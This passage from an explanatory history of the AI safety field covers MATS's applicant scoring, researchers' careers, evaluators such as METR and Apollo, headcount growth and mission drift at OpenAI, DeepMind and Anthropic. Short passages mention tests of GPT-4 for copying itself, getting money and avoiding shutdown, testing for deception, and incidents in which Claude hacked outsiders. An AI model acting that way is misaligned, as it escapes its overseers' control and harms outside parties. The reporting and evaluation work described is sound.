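MATS based the technical skill grade 50 percent on machine learning engineering, 30 percent on software engineering and 20 percent on mathematics. It multiplied the research grade by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was only adjacent to the projects they wanted, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An excellent researcher from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum score. About 600 people reached the last stage, in which mentors ranked those who had applied to their projects.

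MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, and scored from 0 to 100 how closely each list matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1 percent of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, compared with 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. Most of that gap arose before mentors saw any applications. The number of safety courses and groups that applicants listed barely predicted whether mentors ranked them.

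So the program rewards sharing the field's priorities, or at least knowing them, more than having belonged to its clubs. Applicants who have read enough to guess the reference order may also be better prepared, so this need not be favoritism. But a newcomer who thinks the field has its priorities wrong starts at a disadvantage.

By early 2026 the program had trained 446 fellows, and MATS now reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. MATS also reports that about 10 percent have co-founded a startup in the field. The share working in frontier labs is unclear. In 2025 MATS announced that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI institute and several nonprofits, but it didn't give a separate figure for the labs. Its alumni survey counts many of the same jobs as both lab jobs and safety jobs, so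 it doesn't make the share clear either. A few fellows went into making models more capable; *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found two working on pretraining at Anthropic.

The credential from MATS seems to be worth about as much to alumni as the education. When MATS surveyed them in 2025 about what they had gained, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Answering was voluntary, so the respondents were probably the more successful alumni.

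### Careers across labs, nonprofits and government

The field's best-known researchers started before these programs existed. Paul Christiano wrote about alignment on blogs as a student and earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley before he joined OpenAI. In 2021 he left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and he later became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. He has also served as one of Anthropic's first trustees and on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so in less than ten years he has worked for, advised or overseen nearly every kind of organization in the field.

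Jan Leike entered the field through a university doctorate in Australia, supervised by Marcus Hutter, who had also taught Shane Legg. After a short fellowship at Nick Bostrom's institute, Leike went to DeepMind, then to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. Evan Hubinger came through the online forums. In 2019 he was the lead author of a paper on how a trained model could acquire goals its developers never intended, which appeared both as a preprint and as a series of Alignment Forum posts. He then worked at MIRI, moved to Anthropic in 2023 and became a mentor at MATS.

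Ryan Kidd made a career of training AI safety researchers. According to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, he organized a student effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021 while working on a physics doctorate. He became co-executive director of MATS in 2022 and its chief executive in 2026. He also co-founded a shared office for safety researchers in London, awards grants for a funder, and advises or helps govern half a dozen similar organizations.

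Some people take this route into jobs other than research. According to Asterisk, Avital Balwit was a scholar at Bostrom's institute and worked in AI safety grantmaking before she ran communications at Anthropic.

All of these people did well, so their careers show which moves are possible but not how often such moves succeed. MATS publishes figures on its fellows but no comparable figures on the 95 percent of applicants it rejects.

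### METR and the other evaluators

Beth Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she joined Christiano's ARC to lead a project testing new models. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, her team tested it for the abilities a model would need to survive on its own, such as copying itself to another computer, getting money and avoiding shutdown. GPT-4 could do some of this but not all of it. At the end of that year the project became an independent nonprofit, METR. ARC went back to mathematical theory, and Jacob Hilton, who had spent about five years at OpenAI, now runs it.

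Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started in 2023. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a former MATS fellow. He is the person best placed to judge the program's role, and he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," though the quote comes from a MATS advertisement.

The new nonprofits recruited from the same pool of people as the labs they test. According to Transformer, METR hired from frontier labs, Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder close to effective altruism. The overlap has helped because few other people knew how to test a frontier model in 2023, and labs have since let some evaluators work inside their offices. It also means that evaluators often judge the work of former colleagues and friends.

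Governments began hiring people for AI safety work in the same year. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that 75 people there worked on safety by 2025, more than at any nonprofit on its list.

### How fast the field grew

The same post contains the most detailed public headcount. It estimates that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. It also reports that the field grows by 21 to 30 percent a year, but going from 400 to 1,100 in three years requires compound growth of about 40 percent a year. Secondary accounts often repeat both sets of figures despite this inconsistency.

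The lower rates come from curves that the post's author fitted to the whole period since 2010. He assumed that every organization had its present staff from the day it opened, so DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the entire company was a handful of people. The assumption inflates the early staff counts and makes later growth look slower, as he acknowledged to readers who questioned the figures.

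The 40 percent figure errs in the opposite direction. It overstates growth because he counted many organizations in 2025 that his earlier count had left out. His list can be used to estimate a lower limit. If every organization had the same staff in 2022 as in 2025, all the growth would come from new organizations, minus those that closed.

| Kind of work | 2022 count | 2025 count | Yearly growth between counts | Yearly growth the post reports | Yearly growth from new organizations only |
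|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% | 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given | 17% |

Technical research therefore grew by roughly 16 to 26 percent a year. Most of the apparent 71 percent growth in policy and advocacy was not real. Organizations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the non-technical jobs in 2025, nearly three times the number in the earlier count. Some of these organizations hired more people, but the later list is also broader, including groups such as the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on present-day harms.

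The count has errors in both directions. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that his group had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. A reader from a Cambridge institute said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff should have been counted. The estimate of 90 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined is probably too low as well, although Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also thought that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

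Even the highest of these rates is lower than the labs' growth rate. A commenter on the headcount noted that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or 78 percent a year. There are also far more people who want safety jobs than there are jobs. MATS had twice as many applicants for one summer as the whole field had staff the year before.

### AI safety as an epistemic community

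In 2024 the journal First Monday published a study of this system by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. Ahmed, who did the research at Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, came to the subject from outside. According to the center, her earlier work included research on China's social credit system. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student later realizes that the community behind these choices is also shaping what governments and newspapers think about AI.

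Ahmed and her colleagues call this an "epistemic community." Political scientists usually expect members of such a network to also share a policy goal, but Ahmed and her colleagues require only clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They combine this with the concept of an epistemic culture, meaning the habits people in a field use to decide what they know.

Their method was qualitative. They traced where the community's main ideas came from and then examined four "sites" where it does its work:

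- Forums and career advice, which bring people in and tell them which problems matter.
- Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which make the work seem urgent.
- Research papers, which turn a moral concern into technical problems.
- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the funders have chosen.

They found that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student learns from the forums what a good argument looks like, writes one, and gains status among the people who set the standard. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas keep circulating even when a funder disappears, as the Future Fund did.

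MATS's later scoring of risk rankings fits this description well. The study shows much less about whether the community is unusual, because it deliberately excludes other communities and so has no comparison group. Climate scientists and AI ethicists also train their own successors and read each other's work. The way a belief spreads does not show that it is wrong. The four sites are the community's most public ones, while many decisions that matter to the field happen inside labs.

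### Insularity and its defenders

Insiders had noticed some of the same habits. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each what big mistakes the field had made. Nine said it relied too much on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight said it was too insular. Two of them wanted better relations with AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and discrimination, and two wanted more contact with universities. Others objected to the jargon, or to computer scientists who theorize about human values without consulting social scientists.

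Five interviewees thought the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably bad, and four thought too many people deferred to a few leading thinkers. Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, pointing out that nobody had capable general models to experiment on at the time. He now favors experiments.

McLean chose interviewees partly for their range of opinions and partly because he could reach them. All of them took existential risk seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism of MIRI. He warned that when eight people raised a point, the other nine didn't necessarily disagree, because he had not asked everyone about it. The interviews are good evidence that insularity worried respected insiders, but they can't show how many were worried.

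Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the co-authorship links in the selected papers, 83.1 percent joined people in the same field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a field to 90.7 percent.

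The divide is real, but less sharp than the headline figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly rearranged versions of itself, not with other pairs of neighboring fields, which may be just as divided. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community publishes.

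Academics who find the field insular object most to this habit of publishing outside journals and conferences. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers why they avoided academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. According to Transformer, language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's parts do, keep rediscovering old methods. Other critics compare research on scheming AIs with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which a small group of hopeful scientists read too much into what they saw.

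People in the field give three main reasons for working this way. Conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, by which time the model it describes may be out of date. Working with people they already trust also saves time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. And for years, universities did not welcome the subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness to the way people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

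The third reason was strong in 2011 but is weak now that safety is, as Saphra also says, a "super, super hot topic" among students. Trust within a small group is useful, but it favors people who live in Berkeley or London and go to the group's parties. There are capable people elsewhere. In *How much technical talent is there?*, a study that Coefficient Giving paid for, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) gave eight outside consulting firms a three-day safety research task. Five did well enough for at least a conditional recommendation, though the firms wanted an experienced safety researcher to set the direction.

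Speed is the best of the three defenses, and mainstream machine learning researchers also post preprints without waiting for reviewers. But it only excuses skipping review before publication, since others can still check a result afterward. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. Navaie classified the papers alone and was arguing for a new code of conduct, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would be low for a field whose results may help decide whether a model is safe to release.

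### Where the theories fit and where they don't

AI safety work shows several clear signs of becoming a profession. People make careers by moving from one safety job to another, courses lead to those jobs, and MATS now uses a written formula for some of what the Singularity Institute did by reading blog posts. But the headcounts leave out volunteers, so the evidence doesn't show that paid staff do a rising share of the work. Students still run campus groups in their spare time, and there may be more of them than ever.

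MATS has become as formal as you would expect from Staggenborg's study, with three rounds a year and scoring rules. The many jobs in labs and government institutes also fit her finding about institutional channels. Her distinction between entrepreneurs and professionals fits less well, because in AI safety they are often the same people. Barnes, for example, left OpenAI and built METR, and a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded startups. Staggenborg also found that formal organizations made coalitions easier, but AI safety and ethics researchers have mostly stayed separate.

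The field shows the pressures toward sameness that DiMaggio and Powell described. Normative pressure comes from fellows learning from the same mentors and carrying those lessons to their next employers. Copying under uncertainty may explain the rush into mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the rush on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Philanthropic funders' power to impose sameness has probably weakened. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors put about $268 million into safety startups. guneyulasturker, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that many people think the training pipeline is over-optimized for researchers. In 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field.

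DiMaggio and Powell expected professions to be based on university degrees and professional associations, and AI safety only partly fits that pattern. The share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20 percent in the summer of 2024 to 28 percent in the winter of 2025–26, and MATS advertises its fellows' 17,000 citations much as a university department would. But the field has no licensing body and no degree that employers require. MATS still sends newcomers to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for feedback on their ideas.

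## Mission drift at the labs and the safety organizations

Many people who trained in AI safety now work at frontier labs, so the value of their work depends partly on whether the labs still pursue their original goals. When they were small, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made promises that would limit them once they became powerful, and all three have since dropped some of those promises.

Whether a dropped promise shows mission drift depends partly on why the organization dropped it. If money is the cause, promises are likely to change around fundraising. If competition is the cause, leaders are likely to drop promises as rivals catch up and to say they would keep them if everyone else did. If turnover is the cause, the people who made a promise are likely to have left before others abandoned it. Leaders who have honestly changed their minds are likely to be willing to explain why in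 public, and some of their new views are likely to go against their own interests.

### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

| Date | What OpenAI promised | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | To work for humanity without needing to make money | Set up a commercial arm in 2019 |
| April 2018 | To stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, and help it | Left the promise out of its principles in April 2026 |
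| March 2019 | To cap investors' returns and give the nonprofit the rest | Ended the cap in October 2025 |
| July 2023 | To spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligence | Dissolved the team responsible in May 2024 |

Reporters have paid a lot of attention to the word "safely." In the 2015 announcement, the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely" (reproduced in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). The version on OpenAI's website now omits "safely," but MIT Technology Review quoted the sentence with the word included a day after the launch, in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). OpenAI also edited the mission statement in its tax filings. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) linked the final removal of "safely" to the company's restructuring. Willison (2026) compared the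 filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

That cut is weak evidence of drift, because the sentence is almost the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The cut also removed a claim that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, which had not been true since 2019.

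The changes to OpenAI's finances are much stronger evidence. In 2019 OpenAI said that it would need to invest billions of dollars, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise that much while serving its mission. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI produced more wealth than any company ever had, and would hardly affect an ordinary successful company.

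In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. If AGI makes OpenAI very rich, the nonprofit will get roughly a quarter of the gains, instead of nearly everything above the cap. The main reason for the change was clearly money. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round that spring, could have cut its investment sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

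OpenAI says in its defense that it needs capital to carry out its mission. It has a point, because it had already argued in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Its first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI abandoned that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

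OpenAI can therefore say that it changed its method and kept its goal. That defense would be convincing if OpenAI had also given up money or advantage when these conflicted with safety. The best-documented conflict involved its "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was given four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, less than eleven months after OpenAI announced the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do.

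Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, told Fortune in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there had left. Mission drift seems to have started the turnover, since people like Leike and Kokotajlo left after losing arguments. The departures then probably made further drift easier, because fewer people remained to insist on the old goals.

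Nobody can show that OpenAI broke its promise to help a careful rival, because OpenAI decides which rivals are careful and how close they are to AGI. The Charter gives a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In 2023, OpenAI still cited both this promise and the profit cap as safeguards in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles of April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for a rival. Competition is the most likely reason, since the promise required nothing of OpenAI while AGI seemed remote, and OpenAI left it out when several rivals were close behind.

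Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended before the jurors could consider whether the founders had misused his donations, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Because the case was decided on timing, OpenAI's victory is not evidence that it kept its legal promises. A ruling against OpenAI would not have proved mission drift either, since the court would have been deciding what it owed one donor.

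### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's 2014 deal with Google included an ethics board and a ban on military uses, but neither company has published the terms. The board seems to have achieved nothing after its meeting at SpaceX. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google DeepMind now has internal safety committees, including one led by Shane Legg, but their members work for the company they are supposed to check.

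In February 2025 Google also dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

DeepMind lost its independence because its founders sold control to Google in return for money and computing power. After that, they could make requests of Google but not insist on them. The change on weapons is one of the cases that the evidence doesn't settle. Hassabis may have concluded that the world had become more dangerous, or he may have accepted a decision he had no power to stop. Outsiders haven't seen the 2014 terms, so they can't tell whether Google broke them.

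### Anthropic's promises to hold back

Anthropic's earliest promises were vague. It held back Claude's release in 2022, and in March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Some supporters concluded that Anthropic would never advance the frontier of AI capabilities, though it had not clearly said so.

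Anthropic no longer tries to stay behind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but he thinks the race to the top also works better from the front. When candidates choose Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the ones they turned down why. He reports that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has more motive than anyone to believe this, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

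Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was much more precise than the early statements. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In October 2024 Anthropic made the policy more flexible but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*).

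Sixteen months later, Anthropic removed that commitment. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone, but will follow them in some situations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also promises regular reports on the risks of its models, some outside review, and a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments." Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, according to the changelog in a later version.

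The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen." PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

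Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting after joining Anthropic in January 2025, gave a fuller defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His main arguments were these:

- The next safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought models might need protection from state-backed thieves within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause that could last for years.
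- Nobody can find a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of a model helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.
- Rigid rules encourage people to satisfy their wording and not their purpose, and they put pressure on risk assessments.
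- Voluntary pauses were never a core aim. In 2023 he had worked with METR on the idea behind such policies, and METR's explanation allowed a company to continue in some circumstances if its rivals did.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He also admits that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

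Karnofsky's account differs somewhat from Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote that a "collective action problem" drove the change, while Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem and mainly wanted to fix a bad design. His change of mind looks sincere. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his post, one critic found him consistent over the years, but another commenter disagreed, citing his earlier report in favor of "if-then commitments."

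The critic's complaint was about the rest of the company. He wrote that in almost every conversation he had on the subject, Anthropic employees had told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky's sincerity therefore doesn't show whether the company was fair to people who had relied on them.

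Turnover explains little of the change, since Amodei and Kaplan were at Anthropic both when it made the commitment and when it dropped it. Competition explains more. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it expected that it might soon have to keep it, which made the promise worth little. The role of money is harder to judge, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses customers and investors.

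### The stock market listing and Anthropic's critics

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and closer to $1 trillion by the following week. Anthropic had about 40 employees in April 2022 and now has more than 5,000. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew.

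The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined a coalition behind a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it. It also accuses the company of attracting investors and staff with its reputation for safety while "quietly" weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that suits it.

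The signatories agree on little else. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the movement MIRI belongs to; and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos." A few have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Elon Musk's xAI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised it. The list is good evidence that many different people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree on what the company should do.

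Anthropic weakened its main pledge openly. It published the new policy, and its leaders gave interviews about it. The charge about self-improvement is stronger. By October, Anthropic had reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI development work. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without human involvement, and he wants the law to prevent it. But he treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, and his company is moving toward more of it.

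Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had made a more detailed case in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his nine examples, which include $500 billion in deals for computing power, the dropped pause commitment and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Calvin also objected to a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back that explanation.

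Amodei answered that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the policy changes gave the company necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He then listed sacrifices the company had made, such as backing a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make them in several cases. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make real sacrifices and still put growth first when it would have to give up too much.

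Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). Amodei told Anderson Cooper in an interview that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, according to Soares in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), and he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

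A single resignation can't show what thousands of colleagues believe. But public criticism from former employees may understate the discontent, because both OpenAI and Anthropic used to ask some departing staff to promise not to criticize them. Anthropic stopped only after people had condemned OpenAI for the practice, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion.

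Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful lab, because the lab closest to superintelligence might be the most dangerous. Soares writes that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

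Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic had no safety mission to drift from. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company always cared too much about possible catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbot could already do, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety."

### A six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei explained that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision, in a paragraph copied in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,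 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

In February Anthropic refused to promise that it would slow down alone, but nine months later it chose to slow down anyway. Under the tests for mission drift, the delay counts in Anthropic's favor if the company gave something up for it. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

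The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, expects the delay to have little effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the January training run can start with better methods than a November run would have had.

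Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large part of one lab's lead over its rivals, so it is relevant to whether Anthropic gave anything up. But the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, which is what matters to everyone else. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland's group expects it would take about two weeks longer to fully automate AI research and about four weeks longer to automate nearly all office work. With the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

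Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have expected a reputation for caution to be worth more than releasing the model six weeks earlier, although a single day's price is weak evidence of why people bought.

There is better evidence that Amodei changed his mind honestly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that progress in capabilities itself had to slow, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. That view is inconvenient for the head of a company about to sell shares, though less so if new laws also slow his competitors. He still thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz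 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

Anthropic abandoned an important commitment under competitive pressure. But nobody can yet say whether it has drifted from its founding goal of making AI safer, because that depends on whether having a careful lab in the lead reduces the danger for everyone. If it does, Anthropic's growth serves the mission; otherwise, the company has mostly followed a plan that was wrong from the start. A better test would be whether Anthropic gives up its lead or a large part of its revenue for the sake of safety, and it now has public shareholders who would object.

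### Epoch AI, Mechanize and the safety nonprofits

Critics of the safety nonprofits worry more about where the groups' people and skills end up than about changes in their goals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI such as the growth of computing power, received much of its early funding from Open Philanthropy. It created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. In early 2025, many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized for not having been more open.

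That April, Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents attempt tasks and are scored automatically, and labs use these workplaces to train their models. Some effective altruists were angry that people who had built their expertise and reputations with safety donors' money were now helping to speed up AI. The founders replied that automation would make everyone much richer. They have also argued that full automation is inevitable and that people can only choose whether to speed it up. Anthropic's founders held a similar belief but drew a more cautious conclusion from it.

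Neither organization has drifted from its mission. Mechanize is doing what it set out to do, and Epoch, which never promised to slow AI down, still publishes its research. Epoch's donors lost some control over how its staff would use what they had learned, but anyone who funds training or research takes that risk. The evidence can't establish the motives of Mechanize's founders. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI before the company existed, so he at least did not adopt the view to suit his new job, but all three founders stood to make money from the company.

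MIRI, by contrast, has clearly changed its working goal from building superintelligence itself to campaigning to stop anyone from building it. Money and competition don't account for this well, because Yudkowsky had been explaining his growing pessimism in public for years, and the change gave MIRI nothing to sell.

The broader complaint is that safety training supplies workers for capabilities research. The known numbers, such as the two MATS alumni in pretraining, are small, but job titles are a poor guide to who contributes to it, as the history of training from human feedback shows. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, mostly blames senior researchers, not trainees. It argues that they brought dangerous AI closer twice, first by scaling up the GPT models and then by founding a competitor, and that no later safety work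 could make up for it. The post leaves out contributions that count in the researchers' favor, and it admits that its analysis is not balanced.

People can also move the other way. Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Safety work and capabilities work use many of the same skills, so a donor who pays to train a safety researcher is also training someone who could make models more capable. An employer may later decide which work that person does.

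## Protest groups and radical-flank effects since 2023

Bill Hibbard called for a strong public movement in 2003, but lasting street protest against AGI began only in 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs carried on. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

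### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

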